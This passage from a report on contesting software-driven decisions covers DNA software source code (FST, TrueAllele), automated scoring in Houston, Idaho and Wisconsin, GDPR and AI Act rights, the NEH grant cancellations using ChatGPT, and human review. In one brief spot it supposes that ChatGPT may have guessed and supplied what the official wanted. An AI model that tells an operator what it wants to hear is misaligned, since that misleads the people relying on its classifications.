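Rule 707 would rarely affect DNA software, because an expert normally presents the results and Rule 702 applies instead. A judge could still ask about variation between runs, since Rule 702 requires the expert to apply the method reliably to the facts of the case. In *Gissantaner*, ten runs with different seeds would have helped show how much the results varied. If all ten had given LRs in the tens of millions, Neff's remark that no two analyses are the same would not have mattered in practice. If one had given zero, the laboratory would have had to find out why before anyone presented the LR of 49 million to a jury.

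## Can a defendant examine the source code?

American judges usually refuse to make a software company show a defendant its source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 state cases in which the issue arose. Judges ordered access to TrueAllele's code in three, and an appeals court reversed one of those orders. The best evidence on what an examination can achieve comes from a different program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST).

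### What an expert found in FST

The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years from 2011. FST accounts for which alleles are present but not for peak heights, and it calculates its likelihood ratio (LR) directly, without a random walk. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) recounts that for years the city refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order.

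That changed in the federal case of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in a Bronx apartment where he was staying. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that FST gave an LR of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant and the city had to hand it over, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Her protective order barred the defence from discussing it with anyone else. Nathaniel Adams, who later testified in *Caneiro*, read the code for the defence.

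Adams found a function that the city had not described in its publications or testimony. The function adds up the population frequencies of the alleles observed at a locus. If the total reaches 97% in any of four population groups, FST leaves that locus out. About 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) would have two alleles from such a set. Anyone in the other 6% has at least one allele that the laboratory did not find in the sample, so FST ignored evidence that they did not contribute.

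*People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a later New York ruling, explains how the function was added to FST. The city started using FST on April 7, 2011, and the next day it produced a negative LR, which is mathematically impossible, because a programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words from a line of code. The city took FST offline, restored the old code and added the 97% rule as a safeguard. It then reran some old samples instead of repeating the whole validation, and did not tell the state commission that had approved the program.

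Caproni lifted her protective order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. The city did not oppose this but said it stood behind FST. One of its officials had said in an affidavit that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not need the commission's approval. Two prosecution experts in *Burrus* said nobody had tried to hide the rule, since a comment in the code explained what it did. FST's co-developer had told one of them that the rule had dropped out of the published description during editing.

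### How much did the rule matter?

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues could run FST with the rule and without it. They used the city's own validation mixtures, and the rule removed at least one locus in 104 of the 439. They then compared all the mixtures with their true contributors, and 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. The table counts the results that moved to a different verbal category, for example from "moderate" to "strong" support:

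| People compared | Comparisons | Moved towards inclusion | Moved towards exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contributors | 1,245 | 12 | 24 |
| Non-contributors | 28,000 | 43 | 73 |

Matthews and colleagues concluded that the rule skewed results towards including innocent people, but they relied on charts of all four LRs that FST calculates for each comparison, one per population group. The city reports only the lowest of the four, and among those results the rule more often favoured exclusion. There were 23 false inclusions both with and without the rule. The researchers' own figures support the city's claim that the rule had little effect on average, even though the researchers included Adams and two defence lawyers.

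Although the averages don't show it, the rule made FST give a false inclusion in five comparisons and prevented one in five others. A defendant in one of the first five would have faced false evidence because of an undisclosed step that they could not have known to ask about.

A state panel of DNA experts found no merit in the defence lawyers' complaint, and the state inspector general declined to investigate. The courts disagreed with one another. In 2020, the federal Second Circuit upheld the use of FST in *United States v. Jones*, a restaurant robbery case, but the ruling is weak support for FST. Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method* points out that the court would have reversed only for a manifest error and considered the other evidence against Jones overwhelming anyway.

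The same year, the New York Court of Appeals held in *People v Williams* that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists accepted the program. New York Appellate Digest (2020) reports that a lower appeals court then ordered a new trial in another case for the same reason. An appeals court in New Jersey later found that scientists did not generally accept FST. Chun disagreed after a hearing with eight witnesses, and admitted an LR of 476 million in a murder case from 1980. He left the defence to cross-examine the city's experts about the 97% rule, which it could do only because Adams had found the rule.

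### *Pickett* and *Anderson*

In 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Traditional DNA analysis linked Corey Pickett to a ski mask that police found along his escape route, and a program called TrueAllele also linked him to a revolver. No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing. Mark Perlin, its inventor, testified for two days. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him, but the judge refused.

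The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. It held that defendants who show a "particularized need" can see the code of a novel DNA program under a protective order, along with its test records, bug reports and change logs. A judge applying this test should consider:

- whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
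- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else that is particular to the case.

The court reasoned that TrueAllele combines several sciences, including computer science, and that computer scientists could not judge it without knowing whether the code did what its designers intended. No independent expert had checked this. The court also cited earlier code reviews that found errors in a breathalyser, FST and STRmix. STRmix (2021) replied that the court had received inaccurate claims about its program, including one from a tabloid newspaper.

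In March 2026, the federal Third Circuit refused a similar request in *United States v. Anderson*, where TrueAllele had given an LR of 11.5 trillion for DNA on a gun. The defence did not get the source code, but it did get:

- the algorithm, meaning the method of calculation that the code carries out
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the profiles from the gun and the defendant
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university laboratory
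- records of tests on the program's two main parts
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes
- the results that five other programs gave for the same evidence.

Bove wrote that the test under *Daubert* is whether opponents can test a method, and that the available material was enough to test TrueAllele. He described source code as merely the algorithm put into a programming language, and the request for it as a "fishing expedition". The defence had cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, but had not identified an error in TrueAllele. He added that *Daubert* is not a way to obtain documents, and that other rules already require prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence.

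A program's code can differ from its published algorithm. The city's published algorithm for FST used every locus, but the code sometimes left one out. A complete change log would reveal such an omission, but the company writes the log, and Adams testified in *Burrus* that he had seen no log of the changes to FST. The duty to disclose evidence that helps the defense is also a limited safeguard, because it mainly covers what the prosecution has, and a private company owns TrueAllele's code.

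The similar LRs from five other programs are a much better reason for the result in *Anderson*. Even if a coding error had inflated the LR a thousandfold, the correct LR would still have been 11.5 billion. The same degree of agreement would be less reassuring for an LR of 156, like the one for Johnson's first gun, because a jury might see the evidence quite differently if another program gave an LR of 15.

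*Pickett* and *Anderson* conflict less than they seem to because the courts decided different questions. The New Jersey court decided what a defendant could see before cross-examining the inventor of a program that was new to the state. The Third Circuit decided whether the government had proved that the program was reliable, and it counted only forensic scientists, not computer scientists, as the relevant experts. *Anderson* may not settle the question of access for a federal defendant who requests the code under the ordinary disclosure rules and has an expert explain why the case requires it.

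Most other courts have sided with Cybergenetics. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court accepted that scientists could validate TrueAllele without seeing its code, and many later rulings cited it. The *Pickett* court regarded these rulings as a house of cards. In *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, Stephanie Elson replied for the prosecution that several of the later judges had heard experts from both sides before ruling. A Georgia judge refused access as recently as February 2026.

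Elson's request for reconsideration did not prevent disclosure. The trial court issued a protective order for the code on March 1, 2021, and three weeks later the prosecution asked for permission to appeal. Cybergenetics' timeline of the case ends there, and no published ruling appears to describe what the defence found in the code. The New Jersey Supreme Court has since used the *Pickett* test in a case about facial recognition, *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). Fasciale wrote both opinions.

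### Trade secrets and the right to confront a witness

Cybergenetics argues that rivals could copy its program if the code leaked. The best-known reply is legal scholar Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), which Matthews and colleagues cite. She argues that courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. Trade secret law is meant to protect against competitors, and a defendant who wants to check the evidence is not one. A protective order can prevent leaks without keeping the information from the defence.

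The *Pickett* court took much the same view. According to Criminal Legal News, the court suggested that the trial judge borrow terms from a model order used in the federal court in Northern California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes. Lawyers who broke the order could face suspension or prosecution for contempt. If such orders are good enough for technology companies suing each other, they are probably good enough for a murder trial.

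The company's concern is more reasonable when the expert might work for a rival. People who build DNA software are among those best able to review it, and the developers of STRmix regularly testify about other programs. A judge can exclude reviewers who work for a competitor and still allow others. EuroForMix is open source, so such software can be developed without secrecy. Bove suggested that Anderson's lawyers compare TrueAllele's change log with the freely available code of other programs, but that would have told them very little about how TrueAllele works.

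Defendants also rely on the Sixth Amendment, which gives them the right to confront the witnesses against them. They argue that when software produces the key conclusion, questioning only the person who presents it is not enough. In *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele (DiFiore, 2022). It rejected the confrontation argument because the defence had been able to cross-examine Perlin.

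This reasoning is convincing when the witness wrote the program, but most witnesses did not. Richard Torres, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, recalls that for more than six years the city's analysts testified about FST's results without being able to explain how the program produced them. Cross-examining such an analyst can reveal a bad assumption about the number of contributors, but not a function in the code that the analyst doesn't know about.

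### Would testing have been enough?

Developers of DNA software say that testing, rather than reading code, finds errors. Elson's brief quotes a 2020 article by STRmix's developers, who knew of no documented case of someone discovering a coding error by reviewing the code. In their experience, a test produces an odd result and the developers then look for the cause in the code. They considered FST the closest thing to an exception, but said that testing had revealed the 97% rule before anyone confirmed it in the code. An international commission of forensic geneticists had also advised in 2016 that code review was not useful in court, because rigorous validation should expose any errors.

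Torres's account partly supports them. His colleague Clinton Hughes, with help from college interns, built a program that was meant to perform the same calculations as FST. The two programs gave the same answers in many cases but not in others. Hughes's team searched its own code and could not find the reason. They suspected FST, but they could not rule out a mistake of their own until Adams read FST's code.

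Hughes's team got the first warning by rebuilding FST from its published description, a kind of test that validation studies do not include. This took a great deal of work and still left them unable to prove anything. Validation on mixtures from known people would not have revealed the rule, because FST made 23 false inclusions with it and 23 without it. Rerunning FST would not have revealed it either, since the program made the same omission every time.

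That method is even harder to use on a program that searches at random. If TrueAllele's results vary as widely as they did in the Virginia study, two runs on the same sample can differ by a factor of about seven even when nothing is wrong. A faithful copy with similar variation could differ from the original by as much, so comparing a single run of each program would not expose a hidden rule that tripled the LR. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce the normal difference to a factor of about two, and the rule's effect would probably stand out.

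The Champion (2018), a magazine for defence lawyers, considers reading source code much more useful than running the program, and compares it to seeing the blueprints of a house instead of just walking through it. The FST case suggests that each is of limited use without the other. Adams's reading showed that the rule could discard evidence, but not how often it did so or whom it affected. Matthews and colleagues could answer those questions because they could change and run the code and had samples from known people.

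### What access means in practice

An expert may be unable to test the code even after a court orders its disclosure. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics offered an inspection at a time and place of its choosing, under supervision and on video, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett*. The Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard, which supported Pickett's appeal, adds that the expert could have taken only handwritten notes and could not have run the code. Cybergenetics says it had shown its code to defence experts before but could not agree on terms with Pickett's lawyers, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

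A federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered similar access in *United States v. Ellis* in 2021. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reports that the defence teams in both cases were at first expected to read the code on an iPad that allowed no changes. They objected, and won an electronic copy they could run. An expert with only the iPad could have found FST's 97% rule but could not have switched it off to measure its effect.

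Time also limits what an expert can examine. An expert doesn't need to read every line and can start with the parts of the program that decide which data to use. FST's rule had a descriptive name and a comment explaining it, so a programmer who opened the right file would have understood it in minutes. Perlin's estimate that reviewing TrueAllele would take one person 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half working years, assumes reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour. A more realistic problem is that the expert is given too little time, as Adams found during his three-day review of STRmix in *Caneiro*.

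People who are given the software or its data may still have trouble using them. Around 2014, the city shared FST with a professor at Penn State and a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but as far as the city's witness in *Burrus* knew, neither managed to install it. In an earlier case, the city handed over its validation data on paper, so the defence had to scan it and type in part of it. After Matthews and colleagues got FST running, they had to write extra software to process many samples, because the program was built to handle one case at a time. They recommend that laboratories buy only software that can run large batches of tests, and reject contracts that forbid outsiders to review the software or publish their findings.

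The protective order can also keep one defendant from benefiting from another's work. Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on what his experts had found. One of those experts later testified for Anderson. Bove noted that the expert did not point to any specific error from his earlier review, and that Anderson's lawyers had not asked the *Ellis* court to relax its order. Outsiders cannot tell whether the expert had found nothing important or could not discuss what he had found. A better order would protect the code but let experts report any error, and its effect on results, to other defendants whose cases depend on the same program.

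Few experts examine forensic software for defendants. Adams reviewed FST for Johnson, supported Pickett's request and testified in both *Burrus* and *Caneiro*. Matthews and Mats Heimdahl, who also testified in *Caneiro*, submitted a joint statement in *Ellis*. Prosecutors can portray such a small group as partisan, and most defendants cannot afford to hire any of them. A right to see the code would solve only some of the problems that defenders face. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people in American public defence about forensic software. The interviewees described trouble finding experts and learning how the software was developed and used, and said that judges and jurors tended to trust its results uncritically.

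A defendant can gain more from being allowed to run the program than from reading its code. In *Caneiro*, a defence lawyer ran STRmix and exposed the analyst's mistaken exclusion, which no review of the code could have revealed.

### Tests chosen by the defence

Abebe and colleagues propose making better use of such access through what they call robust adversarial testing, an idea borrowed from machine learning, where researchers look for the inputs on which a system performs worst. The defence would describe the kinds of sample that resemble the one in the case, and someone would test the program on those. The court would then hear how badly the program can perform on such samples, as well as its average performance on a vendor's validation set.

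Suppose three people's DNA is on a gun, the smallest contributor left 7% of the DNA, and the defendant's brother had often handled the gun. The vendor reports that its program falsely includes one person in a thousand. The defence asks for 60 laboratory mixtures with the same proportions, each compared with a brother of the smallest contributor. If the program includes six of the 60 brothers, the relevant error rate is about 10%, a hundred times the reported rate. If the program uses a random walk, the testers should also run each comparison several times to see whether it includes the same brothers each time.

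The proposal needs a safeguard against selective reporting by the defence. A lawyer who tries a thousand mixtures will probably find one on which the program fails, and that failure alone is weak evidence about the client's case. Both sides should therefore agree on the type of sample before testing, and the expert should report every result. Testing also requires suitable samples. The defence in *Anderson* had a computer running TrueAllele and thousands of profiles, and could have run something like this test if those profiles included mixtures from known people. Bove's opinion describes this opportunity but does not mention any test by the defence.

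### What to ask for when the system is a language model

Source code explains much less about a language model than about FST. A programmer wrote FST's 97% rule, so another programmer could read it. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies numbers, and what the model does with an applicant's file depends on billions of values, called weights, that the developer set by training. Even an expert with all the code and weights could not predict a decision by reading them, and would have to run the model with the same version, instructions, documents and settings as the original decision. Someone challenging such a decision would therefore need something closer to the package the defence received in *Anderson* than to the code the court withheld.

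*Miles*, the facial recognition case, suggests that a court might start by asking which tools were used and how. Police investigating a fatal shooting searched for matches to a man's Instagram photograph. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth of ten possible matches, while another returned five pictures of him in the top five places. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches. Fasciale ordered the prosecution to identify the tools and explain how investigators had used them. He refused access to the source code for now because Miles did not yet know whether he needed it, but left him free to ask again.

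This order of disclosure would also work for language models. A challenger who has the model's name, version and exact instructions can run the case again, changing one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes. Logs of the original runs would show whether the operator ran the case several times and kept the answer it preferred. None of this requires the provider to reveal how it trained the model.

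The ordinary code around the model deserves the same scrutiny as FST's, because it can contain the same kind of undisclosed rule. Suppose an agency's program accepts only the replies "approve" and "refuse", and asks the model again whenever it gets anything else. For one applicant, the model replies "refuse" in 40% of runs, "approve" in 30%, and "approve, if the landlord confirms the address" in the other 30%. Most replies favour the applicant, but the program discards the conditional approvals and tries again, so the final decision is a refusal in 40 out of every 70 cases, or 57%. A programmer could find this rule by reading a few lines of the agency's code, but someone who tested only the model or saw only the final replies would miss it.

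## How can people challenge automated decisions by agencies and companies?

Outside criminal trials, agencies and companies usually don't have to convince a judge that a system works before they use it to make decisions about people. The person affected has to find out that software was involved, get the reasons for the decision, and persuade someone to review it. How much the law helps depends mostly on who made the decision and where.

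In the United States, due process binds only government bodies, and only when they take away something a person has a legal claim to, such as a benefit or a tenured job. Narrower laws cover some other decisions. A lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, and an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first give them a copy. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

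### A score that teachers could not check

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's students fell 4 points short of the average, a standard error of 2.01 would give a result of −1.99, but a standard error of 1.99 would give −2.01 and put the teacher in the lowest category. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

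SAS kept its calculations secret even from the district, which did not check them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district also told teachers it could not recalculate one person's score alone. SAS would have to rerun the scores for the whole district, the district would have to pay again, and every other teacher's score might change.

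The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let its main due process claim go ahead. His *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) relies on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, although the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to question its director. Smith held that teachers similarly needed a chance to test their own scores. When the district objected that nobody needs to match a score to the last decimal place, he answered that an error of 0.01 could change a teacher's rating. He thought the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy without forcing SAS to reveal its secrets.

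The accuracy that Smith protected was limited to whether SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data, which is closer to verification than to validation. He rejected the teachers' argument that EVAAS was too volatile and biased to be a rational way of judging them, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Under his ruling, a district could use a crude measure but could not dismiss people over a score they had no way to check.

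The case settled before trial. According to a union press release that the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reposted, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores for as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores.

*Banks* also suggests how to treat an output that the operator cannot reproduce. If an agency cancels a benefit because of a language model's answer and the provider then retires the model, the claimant is in much the same position as the controllers. A general description of how the model works would not replace the lost chance to test its answer. The comparison is strongest when the model's answer was the only real evidence, as the laboratory report was in *Banks*.

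### Idaho's budgets and Wisconsin's risk scores

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Around 2011, many budgets fell sharply, and the state's letters did not adequately explain why. When lawyers asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the letters were probably inadequate. In March 2016, trial judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula itself violated due process.

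By then the lawyers had learned that state officials threw out about two-thirds of their original records because of gaps and errors, and fitted the formula to the rest. Winmill required the state to test the formula regularly, set clear standards for appeals, and make sure that people who could not manage an appeal alone had someone to represent them. Unlike Smith, he considered whether the tool worked, not only whether people could check it.

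In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company behind the program would not reveal how it weighed its inputs. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The court allowed the report because Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record, and because the score was not supposed to determine the sentence. It required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about how the program classifies minority offenders.

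| Case | What the person could see | What the court treated as the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | A general description of the method and a list of their students | A chance to test their own score |
| *K.W.* | A lower budget without adequate reasons | Reasons for the cut, a formula that the state tests, and an appeal people can use |
| *Loomis* | The answers and criminal record behind the score | Correct inputs, and warnings to a judge who was free to disregard the score |

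Only the Houston minimum would reliably let someone discover that their own result changes from run to run. A defendant in Loomis's position could correct a wrong conviction date but would not learn that another run had rated them medium risk. Regular testing of the kind Winmill ordered could measure how often results change, but only if the testers run the same cases more than once.

The courts reached different results mainly because of how much the score mattered in each case. Houston had also argued that its score was just one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe this, because the district had made low scores an official ground for ending contracts and had set a target for removing the teachers who got them. The *Loomis* court trusted the sentencing judge to give the score only limited weight.

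### What European law adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies and most public bodies. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Other GDPR articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

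The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seemed to exempt companies that only supply scores to whoever makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates such scores for lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision, but the lender did not know how the score was calculated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that uses a language model to score job applicants for employers, even if a recruiter formally makes the choice.

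A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), dealt with what the person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, the agency must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

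If an organization relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets that person demand that the organization clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and immigration. The right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so an organization cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

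As of December 2026, it is unclear whether people can use that right yet. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, its rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot since August 2026. But an amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in these fields from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These duties include human oversight, record-keeping and telling people that such a system is helping to decide about them. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and kept its original start date, but the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed. A company could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet cover any system. Until a court settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a challenge.

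### Explaining a result that may change

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests explaining a decision by describing how different data would have changed the result. This assumes that the same data always gives the same result. Suppose that a language model refuses a loan application in 60% of runs, and would refuse it in 55% if the applicant earned €200 more a month. The lender runs the higher income once, gets an approval, and tells the applicant that their income was too low. Every statement in this explanation is true, but it is almost worthless, because the higher income had a 45% chance of approval and rerunning the original application would have had a 40% chance.

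A more honest explanation would give both percentages, which would require many runs of each version. The applicant would also learn that they had a substantial chance of being approved on the same facts, which no account of their income could show. The court was considering a credit score and did not discuss stochastic systems, but it required an account of what the agency had actually done with the person's data. If the result depended partly on a random draw, an explanation that omits this is incomplete.

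A model's written reasons for a decision are of limited use in a challenge, because a model can produce a competent argument for either answer, as one did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study of appeals that divided the judges. An applicant can still check the reasons for errors about the facts of the case.

### 1,162 grants and one prompt

The best-documented American dispute over decisions made with a language model concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and cultural projects. In April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office created by President Trump, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how officials chose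 which grants to cancel.

NEH staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the president's orders targeted. They marked 1,162 as not applicable. Justin Fox, a DOGE official who had never worked on grants before, then gave ChatGPT the short description of each of these. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), his prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI or find out how the model interpreted the term. He and his colleague never read the grant applications.

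Because the question included the words "at all", almost any project about people could get a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a plan to digitize old broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only summarized the project and added "#DEI".

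The prompt also made the explanations less informative by asking for the verdict first. Unless the version Fox used reasoned privately before answering, it wrote "Yes." before its explanation, which could then only justify that verdict.

Fox pasted the explanations into a spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. The total included every grant that NEH staff had flagged themselves, so ChatGPT did not account for all of them. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, and DOGE refused. The letter grantees received on April 1 gave the agency's new priorities as a reason and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

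Grantees could reconstruct all this only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them showed how officials had chosen the grants or that they had used AI. Judge Colleen McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. A court reviewing an agency's decision needs everything the officials considered, and it judges the decision by the reasons they gave at the time. An agency that has lost a model's original answer therefore cannot properly defend its decision by running the model again, since the new answer would be a reason produced after the decision. A challenger can still use new runs to show that the original answer was unreliable.

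In May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial. She found that the government had punished viewpoints it disliked, had classified grants by race, religion and sex, among other traits, and had let DOGE make decisions Congress had not authorized it to make. When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's classifications, McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials were responsible for what they did with it. The Miami Herald reports that she permanently barred the government from ending the grants in the lawsuit, or from ending other grants on the grounds she had rejected.

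The ruling makes it hard for an agency to blame its software, but it does not settle whether an agency may rely on answers that vary or make no sense. McMahon discussed many of the stranger explanations but wrote that their coherence did not affect the free speech claim. She declined to rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of the prompt could explain most of the answers equally well. Rerunning the same descriptions with a prompt that defines DEI and omits "at all" would help show which explanation is right.

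A different answer from ChatGPT might not have saved a grant. DOGE also reviewed about 400 grants that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and the American Council of Learned Societies found that DOGE presumed these were wasteful unless they matched the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Someone challenging a decision therefore needs to know both the model's answer and how officials used it.

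### Insurance and hiring

Disputes with private companies are at an earlier stage and mostly concern what the company promised or had to disclose. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families of elderly patients allege that the insurer used a prediction program called nH Predict, rather than doctors, to decide when to stop paying for nursing care. UnitedHealth replies that the program only guides its staff. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue a claim for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

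The families also allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, then of every 10,000 patients refused, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The 90% figure can't be taken as the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a right of appeal achieves little when hardly anyone uses it. Nobody would review the denials of the other 9,980 patients, and the insurer would learn almost nothing about whether it had treated them correctly.

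In January 2026, two job applicants in California sued Eightfold, a company whose software rates candidates for employers. They argue that its ratings are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should be able to see them and correct mistakes. Eightfold rejects the allegations. Like the argument that succeeded against SCHUFA, theirs would place duties on the company that produces the score, not only on the one that uses it. It would help an applicant whose report contained a job they had never held, but it may not help someone whose details were correct and who would have scored higher on another run, because the law on consumer reports is mainly about accurate information.

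### Does a human reviewer help?

Most of these rules depend on a person being willing and able to overrule the machine, and experiments give reason to doubt that people will. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study of hiring, Wilson and colleagues found that people choosing between candidates followed strongly biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

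*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. When a refused applicant's file goes to a second official who can see the first one's conclusion, the second official may therefore defer to it, just as a reviewer might defer to an algorithm.

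Low override rates are harder to interpret. Polish job centres once used a program to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks changed its choice in fewer than 1% of cases. That could mean that the clerks deferred to it, that they lacked time, or that it was usually right. The NEH record is easier to interpret because many of the explanations were plainly poor. McMahon noted that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McDonald did disagree with it but had no power to act on his disagreement.

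In their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, European regulators count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so merely approving results is not enough. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied Article 22 to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

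Even a conscientious reviewer may not reduce the number of errors. Suppose a system gets 10% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of its mistakes but also overturn 5% of its correct decisions. The uncaught mistakes make up 6% of all cases and the new ones 4.5%, so 10.5% of the final decisions are wrong, slightly more than without review. An agency can check for this by slipping files with known answers, including some with deliberately wrong recommendations, into its reviewers' ordinary work.

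To decide a case afresh, a reviewer needs the original file and the rule that applies to it. Even a careful reader could not have done this from the short descriptions in NEH's spreadsheet. The reviewer should also reach and record a view before seeing the system's answer, because a recommendation is hard to ignore once read. The system's output can then help, for example by pointing to a document the reviewer missed.

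If the system is a language model, a reviewer would learn more from running it several times than from a single answer with a fluent explanation. If two of five runs approve the applicant, the reviewer can read the best argument on each side and check both against the file. If all five refuse, the reviewer still has to check the arguments against the file, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

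## What must be recorded so that a decision can be checked later?

A reviewer can rerun a case only if someone kept what the original run used. The NEH grantees had to sue the government to learn what officials had typed into ChatGPT. An operator has to save these records when the system runs, because the exact model version or database state may be gone a month later.

### The contents of a record

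For a decision made with a language model, a sufficient record contains the following:

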